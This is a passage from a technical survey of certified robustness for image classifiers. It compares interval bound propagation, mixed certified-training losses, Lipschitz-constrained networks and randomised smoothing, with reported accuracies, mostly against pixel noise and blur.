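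$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here *y* is the correct label and 𝔼 is the average over the data. Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, which takes too long to repeat for every image at every training step. Practical methods therefore estimate it from below or above.

Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss over *S*(*x*) from below. An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) moves through *S*(*x*) in small steps that increase the loss, and the network trains on the worst image the attack finds. The attack may miss a worse one, so a low adversarial loss does not prove that the network is robust.

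In its original form, certified training uses an upper bound on the maximum loss over the set of perturbed pictures. A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, and the loss at that margin, called the verified loss, is the upper bound. With two classes, a verified loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the margin bound is positive and the picture is certified.

Most current methods get this bound from IBP. Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it in terms of the centre μ and the radius ρ (half the width) of each range. A layer with weights *W* and offsets *b* turns them into

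$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\,\rho$$

and a ReLU then acts on the two ends μ′ − ρ′ and μ′ + ρ′ separately. For example, a neuron with weights (2, −1) whose inputs have centres 0.5 and 0.4 and radius 0.1 gets the centre 0.6 and the radius 0.3. This takes two multiplications per layer instead of one, and gradient descent can work through both.

At the start of training, the bounds on a deep network are so wide that the verified loss mostly reflects their looseness. The network could reduce it most easily by shrinking all its weights, which would leave every picture with nearly the same scores. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced IBP training in 2019, therefore increased the noise radius ε gradually from zero over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). Over the same period, they shifted from the clean loss to the verified one by lowering κ from 1 in

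$$\kappa\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$$

### Mixing bounds with attacks

The true worst case usually lies between the two estimates. If a picture's smallest margin is 0.2, the attack finds 0.5, and IBP can only prove that the margin is above −3, then the true worst-case loss is 0.60, the adversarial loss is 0.47 and the verified loss is 3.05. Training on the verified loss would heavily penalize the network for this picture, even though the network classifies it correctly, by a small margin, under every allowed perturbation.

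*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2023) introduces SABR, a training method that avoids this. An attack first finds a picture with a high loss, and IBP then bounds the loss over a small box around it, whose sides are a fraction τ of the full box's. The smaller box gives much tighter ranges. The result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, because a picture elsewhere in the full box may have a higher loss, but training only needs a useful estimate. A separate verifier provides the certificate later.

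The same idea applies to a blur segment. For the margin 0.8 − ReLU(*z* − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − *z*), whose true minimum is 0.3, IBP on the whole range gave a lower bound of −0.2. If an attack first finds that *z* = 1 is a worst case, IBP on the interval from 0.9 to 1 gives exactly 0.3.

De Palma and colleagues (2024) showed that a weighted average of the two losses does a similar job. Their MTL-IBP loss is

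$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

With α = 0.05, the loss in the example above is 0.05 × 3.05 + 0.95 × 0.47 = 0.60, which happens to match the true worst case. Losses of this kind are *expressive*, meaning that a single parameter can move them from the adversarial loss (α = 0) to the verified loss (α = 1). Of two related losses, CC-IBP averages the adversarial and verified margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP takes a weighted geometric mean of the adversarial and verified losses.

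Networks trained with mixed losses take more work to verify. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos checked their software by retraining networks with published settings on CIFAR-10 for noise of ±2/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this noise changes each value by at most two steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. The table gives their results. The third column uses CROWN, a linear relaxation that makes a single pass without splitting, and the last column gives an upper limit on certified accuracy.

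| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

For the IBP network, CROWN's count is 4 points below the upper limit set by the attacks, so a better verifier could add little. For the MTL-IBP network, the gap is 19 points, and splitting closes most of it. De Palma and colleagues used a complete verifier and reported a certified accuracy of 63.24% for these settings. A study that used only CROWN would rank IBP training above MTL-IBP, although a complete verifier certifies several points more for MTL-IBP than the upper limit for IBP.

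### Why a looser bound can train a better network

Training with IBP often produces higher certified accuracy than training with much tighter relaxations, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst case and might be expected to train better networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) studies this puzzle. Too little training does not explain it, because the networks for two of the tighter relaxations, CROWN and DeepZ, were trained for 100 epochs, and training them longer did not improve the results.

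Gradient descent also needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, and tight bounds can make the loss jump. CROWN keeps only one of the triangle's two lower lines, *y* ≥ *v* if the range of the ReLU's input *v* extends further above zero than below it, and *y* ≥ 0 otherwise. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + *y*, and *v* ranges from −1 to *u*. At *u* = 0.99, CROWN's lower bound on the margin is 0.5. At *u* = 1.01, CROWN uses the other line and the bound drops to −0.5. The loss jumps from 0.47 to 0.97, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. IBP's bound is 0.5 in both cases.

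CROWN's loss can also change steeply where it is continuous. The upper line over an unstable ReLU has slope *u*/(*u* − *l*), which depends on both ends of the input range. When the range shifts from [−0.1, 0.1] to [−0.05, 0.15], the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Passing a formula through five such ReLUs multiplies their slopes together, so its coefficient can rise from 0.03 to 0.24. IBP doesn't use these slopes, and the same shift only raises the upper end of each ReLU's output from 0.10 to 0.15.

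Training a network on IBP bounds produces weights for which those bounds are fairly tight. IBP's error on the trained network can therefore be small, even if the bounds were loose for the random initial weights.

The paradox depends on the size of the perturbation. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the output, and it can move towards pure IBP during training. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods thoroughly on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% for perturbations of ±2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP. For ±8/255, IBP was slightly ahead, with 35.35% against 34.41%. The best CROWN-IBP settings kept a substantial share of the tighter bound to the end of training for the smaller perturbation, but almost none of it for the larger one.

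### What the bounds do to the weights

Certified training lowers clean accuracy for two reasons. The first comes from the images themselves, where some useful details are so faint that the permitted noise can erase them. Suppose two neighbouring pixels differ by 0.05 at the edge of an object. Noise of ±8/255 can shift each pixel by 0.031 in opposite directions, which is enough to reverse the difference. Any classifier that is robust to this noise therefore cannot rely on such edges, regardless of how its robustness is proved.

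The other reason is that the IBP formula ρ′ = |W|ρ ignores cancellation, so training can penalize a network even where it is robust. For example, let two neurons compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, with both ReLUs always on, and let the next layer add them. The sum is 2*x*₁, which noise of ±ε changes by at most 2ε, but IBP gives a radius of 4ε. Training on IBP bounds therefore favours a network that uses *x*₁ directly. That change is easy here, but in general the network is limited to small weights and paths that agree in sign, and the tightness theorems of Mao and colleagues show how few sign patterns this allows.

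Among the networks retrained on CIFAR-10 with noise of ±2/255, the IBP network's accuracy was 13 points lower than the MTL-IBP network's on clean images and 11 points lower under attack. If IBP had traded clean accuracy for true robustness, its network should have withstood more attacks. So at this radius the bounds, and not robustness, account for the difference between the two methods.

The case is less clear for ±8/255. With the same procedure, the MTL-IBP network had a clean accuracy of 54.34% and withstood attacks on 38.06% of the pictures, while the IBP network had 48.04% and 36.93%. The gap is narrower because both networks do badly. Some of this poor performance must come from details that the noise really can erase, but we can't tell from these figures how much is due to that and how much to the bounds.

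Melis and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks often have better clean accuracy and withstand attacks better than networks trained for certification, but they are generally hard to verify. A network can withstand every attack even when any bounds that are practical to compute are too loose to certify it.

### Current figures for pixel noise

Each cell in the table gives the clean accuracy, then the certified accuracy, of one tuned network from Kaulen and colleagues. That network was chosen from several that balance the two accuracies differently. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

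| Training | MNIST, ±0.3 | CIFAR-10, ±2/255 | CIFAR-10, ±8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ±1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.52 / 94.00 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94 / 93.25 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 98.77 / 93.43 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

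On MNIST, certified training lowers clean accuracy only slightly, even though the noise is large. The digits are nearly white on nearly black, so a change of ±0.3 can't turn a white pixel black or a black pixel white. Photographs don't have this margin. Ordinary networks can exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best clean accuracy in the ±8/255 column is about 40 points lower, with certificates for about a third of the test pictures.

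The mixed losses help mainly when perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10 at ±2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP exceed IBP by 8 to 9 points in certified accuracy and by even more in clean accuracy. At ±8/255, the certified accuracies of all four methods are within a point of each other. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, since plain IBP still produces some of the best networks there.

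These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of tuning on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on a held-out fifth of the training images, each resulting set of networks was strictly worse at ±2/255 than its test-tuned counterpart. Selecting an architecture by its test results would inflate its score in the same way.

### Comparing trade-off curves

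Each training method produces a curve of clean and certified accuracies, depending on its settings. For example, increasing α in MTL-IBP generally makes networks easier to certify but less accurate on clean images. Kaulen and colleagues compare the methods' *Pareto fronts*. A network is on the front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

To find each front, they tuned all the training settings together in three separate searches of 100 training runs each. They scored networks with incomplete verifiers during the searches, then ran α,β-CROWN on the most promising ones with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds produced the same fronts and, for MTL-IBP with ±2/255, reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

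Tuning alone produced gains as large as those that papers usually credit to a new method. The table compares published and tuned results for a single architecture, so differences in architecture can't explain the gains.

| Method and benchmark | Published earlier (clean / certified) | After tuning (clean / certified) |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, Tiny ImageNet, ±1/255 | 28.85 / 20.46 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10, ±2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 |
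| IBP, CIFAR-10, ±8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 |

This is a serious problem for comparisons between architectures. If someone had trained a new design with the settings in the last column and compared it with a published result from the middle column, the new layers would have appeared to add 12 points of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. A fair comparison requires tuning the training separately for each architecture and then comparing the curves.

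The settings that mattered most were often those that balance the losses, such as α for MTL-IBP and τ for SABR. IBP did better with more training on the clean loss than earlier work had allowed. Tuning one setting can be enough if the others are already good. Kaulen and colleagues started from De Palma and colleagues' expert settings for MTL-IBP and trained with 20 values of α. The full search matched the resulting curve and could improve on it for CIFAR-10 with ±2/255.

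Chance also affects the curves, because each network on a front came from a single training run. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three random seeds, some settings no longer belonged on the front. The largest standard deviation was about half a percentage point, so they count only larger differences from earlier results as significant.

### The usual network and how it starts

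Nearly all of this work uses CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. According to *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024), it has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters of size 3 × 3. Only the third convolutional layer has stride 2. They are followed by a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. For a 32 × 32 image, the network has about 230,000 ReLUs, two and a half times as many as CNN5, and more than half of them are in the first two layers. Training CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with SABR takes about four hours on one desktop graphics card.

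CNN7 owes its place partly to changes that Shi and colleagues made in 2021 to the starting weights and the normalisation. A little algebra shows why the starting weights matter. If a neuron has *n* inputs and its weights are random Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, IBP multiplies the radius by *n*σ√(2/π) on average. The ReLU then halves the average width, because about half of the possible values are negative. The ranges keep the same average width from layer to layer if

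$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}$$

The usual starting weights for ReLU networks have a standard deviation of σ = √(2/*n*), which keeps the size of the signals steady but not the width of the ranges. In a 3 × 3 convolutional layer with 64 input channels, *n* is 3 × 3 × 64 = 576, and these weights make the ranges about 13.5 times wider. After four such layers, the ranges are more than 30,000 times wider. Shi and colleagues use starting weights with a low variance, which prevents this growth early in training.

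Weights this small would make the signals fade from layer to layer, but CNN7 applies batch normalisation before every ReLU, which rescales the signals without changing the tightness. IBP training also tends to switch neurons off, because a ReLU that is off for every permitted input has an output range of zero width. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing to the classification. Kaulen and colleagues explain that batch normalisation reduces the imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

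An architecture can therefore look unsuitable for certified training because its starting weights were wrong. A search that compared wide and narrow layers using the usual starting weights would penalise the wide one for an explosion that a different σ prevents.

### Width, depth and smaller networks

Mao and colleagues found that width loosens IBP bounds before training, but a wider version of CNN7 did better in their experiments with trained networks. Kaulen and colleagues tested this finding on CIFAR-10 with ±2/255 by tuning the training separately for four other networks: the wider CNN7, a narrower one, the shallower CNN5 and the deeper CNN9. They kept each architecture, including its width, fixed during its search and varied only training settings such as the learning rate, the schedule and the loss weights.

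The wide CNN7 did very well across the range but was not always the best architecture. For SABR, standard CNN7 networks made up more than half of the combined front, especially where certified accuracy was high. The MTL-IBP front included three standard CNN7 networks and one CNN5, and the CROWN-IBP front also included one CNN5. For plain IBP, one standard CNN7 reached the front and performed comparably to the wide networks near it.

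The best width therefore depends on the training method and on the balance between the two accuracies. A network's place on the curve also depends partly on the verifier's time limit, which was only 300 seconds per picture in this experiment. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may have put the wide networks at a disadvantage. With more time, the verifier might have found more certificates for them.

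Shrinking a network's weights has some of the same effect as using a smaller architecture. Certified training often adds an ℓ₁ penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. IBP's radii are sums of the same absolute values, so the penalty directly narrows the ranges. It also drives many weights close to zero. Removing those weights would compress the network with little effect on its bounds, so the number of filters is a poor measure of a trained network's effective width.

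Training can also remove almost all differences between architectures. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) trained three MNIST networks against an attacker who can overwrite a small square of the image. The table gives certified accuracies for 2 × 2 squares by the number of square positions considered per image during training.

| Positions considered | Two convolutional layers | Four convolutional layers | Fully connected |
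|---|---|---|---|
| One, at random | 82.57% | 81.87% | 84.32% |
| Ten, at random | 87.31% | 87.54% | 88.13% |
| All | 91.38% | 91.63% | 91.47% |

Considering all patch positions instead of one raised certified accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Changing the architecture changed it by at most 2.5 points, and by only 0.25 in the last row. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.4% and 98.8%. Under the neighbourhood method, the fully connected MNIST networks had scored well below the convolutional one for small kernels. Here the fully connected network matches or slightly outperforms the others, and with all positions it trained about eight times faster than the four-layer network. These results are for patches rather than blur, and MNIST is an easy dataset, but they are a reason not to treat a ranking of ordinarily trained networks as a property of their architectures.

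### Does blur cost less?

Blur seems to ask less of a network than noise does. For one type of blur, the permitted pictures lie on a segment, not in a box with 3,072 dimensions. The losses above carry over with few changes. Let *z* be the strength variable of Brückner and Lomuscio, *x*(*z*) the blurred picture and *s* the greatest strength. A mixed loss for blur could then be

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}\big([0,s]\big) + (1-\alpha)\max_{z \in \{0,\; s/10,\; \dots,\; s\}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x(z)),\, y\big)$$

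The second term uses eleven evenly spaced strengths instead of a PGD attack. On a segment, this grid will usually come very close to the true worst case, though a comparable grid is impossible in a box of 3,072 dimensions.

The first term is also tighter than it would be for noise, at least to begin with. When the verifier merges the first layer with the layer that encodes the blur, the first layer's output has a radius of ½*s*|*Wr*|, where *r* is the change in each pixel at full blur. Suppose a filter has 27 random Gaussian weights, and a full blur changes every pixel beneath it by 0.1. The average radius is then about 1.2 times as large as under noise of ±2/255, and less than a third as large as under ±8/255, even though the blur changes each pixel by more than three times as much as the larger noise.

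To narrow a filter's range under noise, certified training has to reduce the sum of the filter's absolute weights. Under blur, it can keep large weights as long as the filter responds little to the change *r*. Coarse filters meet this condition in most pictures, but fine ones often don't. Certified training against blur should therefore discourage fine filters specifically, rather than all large weights as training against noise does.

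This advantage shrinks after the first ReLU, where IBP returns to a box. CNN7 has six layers after the first, so most of the looseness remains. Splitting the segment during training would help, but ten pieces take ten times the computation. A method like SABR could get much of the benefit from a single short piece near the worst strength.

For weak blur, a network may not need certified training. Brückner and Lomuscio's residual network had only adversarial training, yet it kept most of its certificates against box blur up to strength 0.4. At full strength it lost most of them, in every case because a real counterexample existed, so the network would have to change to be certified there. The eleven-strength term alone would train it toward robustness, and the splitting verifier could then be used to prove the certificates.

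Certified training against weak blur should reduce clean accuracy much less than training against ±8/255 noise does. For strong blur, the certified fractions don't show how large the drop is, because they leave out clean errors. Measuring it directly would require training one architecture with and without the blur loss and reporting both accuracies at several blur strengths.

Researchers have begun to train networks for these perturbations. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) addresses motion blur from camera shake and the failures it might cause in critical applications. In *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025) consider changes to an image's frequencies, the striped patterns of different widths that add up to the image. The two problems are closely related because, away from the borders, a blur multiplies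 the contrast of each pattern by its own factor.

Much of blur's advantage depends on having a single variable. If each kernel entry may vary separately between *l*<sub>ij</sub> and *u*<sub>ij</sub>, the first layer's range for a filter *w* has the width

$$\sum_{i,j} (u_{ij}-l_{ij})\,\big|\,w\cdot(x * U_{ij})\,\big|$$

where *x* ∗ *U*<sub>ij</sub> is a shifted copy of the picture. For a 5 × 5 kernel this is a sum of up to 25 absolute values. A filter can no longer keep its range narrow by ignoring one pattern of change. It has to respond weakly to every shifted copy of the picture, including the unshifted one that it needs for recognising the object.

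## Networks whose sensitivity is limited by construction

A designer can restrict a network's layers so that, whatever the weights, the output changes only slowly as the input changes. The scores on the unblurred image are then enough to certify it, without bound propagation. Certified training, by contrast, favours weights that are easy to bound, but a verifier must still check each image.

### A blur certificate from one run of the network

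The L2 length ‖*v*‖ of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. The L2 *Lipschitz constant* of a network *F* is the smallest *L* for which

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'$$

so it limits how much the network can magnify any change in its input. If the list of scores moves by a distance *d*, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·*d*. The worst case is when one score falls by *d*/√2 and the other rises by the same amount.

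A blur of strength *z* changes the picture by *z* times *r*, the pixel change at full blur, so up to strength *s* the picture moves by at most *s*‖*r*‖. If *m* is the margin between the top two scores on the sharp picture, the prediction is safe when

$$m > \sqrt{2}\,L\,s\,\|r\|, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|}$$

This applies the general certificate in *Lipschitz Thinking* to a blur segment. With *L* = 1, a margin of 0.8 and ‖*r*‖ = 2, the certificate covers strengths up to about 0.28. In a 32 × 32 colour image, ‖*r*‖ = 2 means that each of the 3,072 values typically changes by 0.036. If a stronger blur typically changes them by 0.1, ‖*r*‖ is 5.5 and the certificate only covers strengths up to 0.10 at the same margin.

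The certificate holds for every picture within a distance of 0.8/√2 = 0.57, so it also covers blurs at other angles that move the picture less than that. Checking this takes one convolution per angle and no further runs of the network. Mixtures of several blurs need no separate check, because a mixture never moves the picture further than its strongest component would. Independent sensor noise of ±0.01 on every pixel can have a length of 0.55, which is nearly the whole certified distance. Raising a single entry of a universal kernel by 0.1 moves a uniform mid-grey picture by 2.8, well beyond the certified distance.

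### What the length of the change leaves out

The formula uses only the length of *r*, not its direction, so the certificate has to allow for the most harmful change of that length. This can make it very loose, because a blur may change the input in a much less harmful way. In the earlier example of a neuron with weights (1, −1), a full blur changed the neuron's value by only 0.1, but multiplying the length of the weights by ‖*r*‖ gives a limit of 0.91, about the same as plain IBP's 0.9.

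For a one-variable blur, running the network at several blur strengths recovers much of the loss, because each run gives a new margin and a new safe distance around its point on the segment. In the example with ‖*r*‖ = 2, suppose the network gives the same label at strengths 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, with a margin above 0.36 each time. Each run then certifies every strength within 0.125 of its own, so the four together cover the range from no blur to full blur.

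This works only if *L* is known and small. *Lipschitz Thinking* shows an ordinary ResNet-56 whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image drops from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its *L* must be at least 100. Any provable bound on *L* for such a network would probably be much larger, and the number of runs grows in proportion to that bound.

### Layers that cannot amplify a change

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix *W*, which is the largest factor by which *W* can stretch an input. A ReLU's constant is 1. The product is easy to compute but often far larger than the network's actual constant. For example, if one linear layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse, the pair leaves every input unchanged and so has a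 constant of 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 4. With twenty layers alternating in this way, the product is over a million.

Orthogonal layers avoid this because they preserve the length of every input. All their singular values are 1, so their product across layers stays at 1 however many layers there are, whereas IBP's bounds loosen with depth.

There are several ways to keep a layer orthogonal, or at least to keep its constant at or below 1:

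- Dividing the weights by their largest singular value is the simplest, but it leaves the other singular values free to shrink. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies these ideas to object detectors, keeps all of them close to 1 so that the training signal doesn't fade on its way back through the layers.
- Björck's iteration replaces each singular value σ, once scaled to at most 1, by σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.
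- A formula can turn any unrestricted matrix θ into an orthogonal one. For instance, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal, so training can adjust θ freely.
- The training algorithm can move the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Convolutions are harder to constrain because the patches that a filter reads overlap. *LipSSD* reshapes each layer's filters into a matrix, makes that matrix nearly orthogonal and then scales it down. The scaling is needed because, with 3 × 3 filters and stride 1, each pixel belongs to up to nine patches, so the unscaled layer could still stretch a change by a factor of 3. Other methods work on the image's frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the borders acts on each frequency separately, so its constant is at most 1 if it doesn't amplify any frequency. These methods usually require a Fourier transform and its inverse in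 every layer, even after training.

An error in computing *L* can invalidate the certificates. The standard method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes *L* too small and the certified distance too large. *Lipschitz Thinking* also reports flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the software of GloRo, a training method of this kind. In one of their demonstrations, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

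### Orthogonal layers and fine detail

Orthogonality has a drawback for blur in particular. The first layer is linear, so the certificate can use the length of *W*₁*r*, the change after that layer, in place of ‖*r*‖:

$$m > \sqrt{2}\,L_{\text{rest}}\,s\,\|W_1 r\|$$

where *L*<sub>rest</sub> is the constant of the layers that follow. In the earlier picture of one-pixel stripes, a first layer that averages three neighbours shrinks the changes made by a three-pixel blur from 0.4 to 0.13, so the same margin would certify about three times the strength. An orthogonal first layer gains nothing, because ‖*W*₁*r*‖ equals ‖*r*‖ for every blur.

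Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution with stride 1 and wrap-around borders preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can shift a picture and flip its sign, but it can't average neighbouring pixels. With several channels, an orthogonal layer can move fine detail into separate channels, and later layers may give those channels little weight. For blur, however, a layer whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 may be better than an orthogonal one, at least at the input. A layer that averages pixels there would lower the margin on pictures whose class depends on fine detail, so only an experiment could show whether it helps overall.

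### Depth, activation and residual form

Hu and colleagues based their network, LipNeXt, on this theorem. Each block shifts some channels by one pixel in each of four directions, mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and applies an activation function. They tested networks of different sizes on 400 ImageNet classes, using certificates for an L2 distance of 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 layers to 64 raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers did no better. With the number of parameters fixed at a billion, certified accuracy varied by no more than 1.4 points across depths from 8 to 128 layers and was highest at 32.

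A ReLU erases changes in negative inputs, so orthogonal layers separated by ReLUs can't represent even |*x*| without reducing its slope somewhere. Most designs therefore use activations that preserve length, such as MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Hu and colleagues tried four such activations on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy varied by less than a point.

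Residual blocks offer another way to use ReLUs. Adding a skip connection to a branch of constant 1 can give a block of constant 2, so designers build the limit into the whole block. One such block computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where ‖*W*‖ is the largest singular value of *W*. With a single input, *W* = 1 and *b* = 0, this is *x* − 2 ReLU(*x*) = −|*x*|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any function with constant 1 on a bounded set, as long as it has a single output.

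Fewer types of layers are available for these networks than for ordinary ones. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, adds stride, dilation and grouping because many recent orthogonal layers support only the plain 3 × 3 convolution. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. An architecture search limited to networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could use only layers with a known construction that keeps the constant at 1.

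### Accuracies at L2 distances

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt and for BRONet, a convolutional network that Lai and colleagues published in 2025. The last three columns show certified accuracies for L2 distances of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, which papers write as 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. "Generated" means a diffusion model supplied extra training images.

| Network | Parameters | Training pictures | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
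|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | with generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | with generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

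Training on generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points, more than any change of architecture in the table. The type of orthogonal layer matters less than older papers suggest. A 2021 network whose layers use the Cayley transform, another formula for orthogonal matrices, reached only 61.4% at 36/255. When Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of orthogonal layer, all trained with generated data, the Cayley layers reached 77.7%, and all seven were between 76.4% and 78.3%.

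On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255. BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and was trained with generated pictures, has 52.3% clean accuracy and 40.7% certified accuracy at the same distance. A LipNeXt trained for a distance of 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that distance.

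These are L2 results, and the experiments did not include blur. For a picture with ‖*r*‖ = 2, certificates at the three CIFAR-10 distances cover blur only up to strengths of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.21. This probably understates what the networks could achieve against blur, since the certificates cover changes in every direction. Brückner and Lomuscio's ResNet18 had no built-in limit on its sensitivity, yet their splitting verifier certified 46 of 50 pictures for size-9 box blur up to strength 0.2. Running a constant-1 network at a few strengths per picture would give a fairer comparison.

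### Voting over randomly blurred copies

Randomised smoothing limits sensitivity without restricting the layers. It changes the input at random many times, runs an existing *base* classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent label. The random change is usually noise added to the pixels, but *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses random blur when certifying against blur.

Their method relies on the fact that blurring a picture with a Gaussian (bell-curve) kernel of variance α and then with one of variance β is the same as blurring it once with variance α + β. If the picture already has a blur of variance α, applying a random blur to it is therefore the same as applying a random blur to the original picture with all the blur's possible variances increased by α.

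A short calculation turns this into a certificate. Let the random variance β follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, and let *p* be the probability that the base classifier gives the correct label. An existing blur of variance α shifts the distribution to the right, which multiplies its density by e<sup>α/μ</sup> wherever the shifted density is above zero. The probability of an error, originally 1 − *p*, can therefore grow at most by that factor. The correct label keeps its majority as long as

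$$e^{\alpha/\mu}\,(1-p) < \tfrac12, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha < \mu \,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

With μ = 10, a probability of 90% certifies variances up to 16, and 99% certifies up to 39. A variance of 16 is a standard deviation of four pixels, which is a heavy blur for a 32 × 32 picture. The composition rule is exact for ideal Gaussians but approximate for the sampled and truncated kernels that software uses.

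Li and colleagues tested 500 pictures from each dataset. The last column gives the accuracy under attack of an undefended network with the same architecture.

| Dataset | Largest variance | Certified accuracy | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 | 90.6% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 63.6% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | 36 | 51.6% | 8.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack left the smoothed classifier at 65.8%, so a better proof could add only about two points.

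### Sampling cost and compositions

The probability *p* is unknown, so one has to estimate it from a finite number of votes. Li and colleagues used 100,000 votes per picture to compute a lower limit on *p* that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike one from a verifier. Certification usually took up to 200 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet, depending on the transformation. The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, not to the base classifier, so each prediction also requires running the base classifier many times.

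The number of votes limits how much blur one can certify. With μ = 10 and 1,000 unanimous votes, the lower limit on *p* is about 99.3%, which is enough to certify variances up to 43. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the maximum certified variance is 89, so a hundred times the computation roughly doubles the range.

In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to combinations of transformations. They bound how quickly the smoothed classifier's score can change with the transformation's parameters, then add up this bound along a path from no change to the strongest change. When they cannot derive a formula for the bound, they estimate it numerically, which adds a second error to the one from sampling. They used 1,000 votes per picture.

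The extension does not improve on TSS for Gaussian blur alone. Both methods reach 59% certified accuracy on ImageNet, and TSS is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, 75.4% to 74.2%. The extension does better on some combinations of transformations, such as brightness with translation, where it raises certified accuracy on ImageNet from 2% to 46%. For blur combined with translation, brightness and contrast, Korzh and colleagues report 20% and list no competing result. Li and colleagues had reported 32.8% for the same four transformations, with wider ranges for at least the last three.

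### Why motion blur doesn't fit

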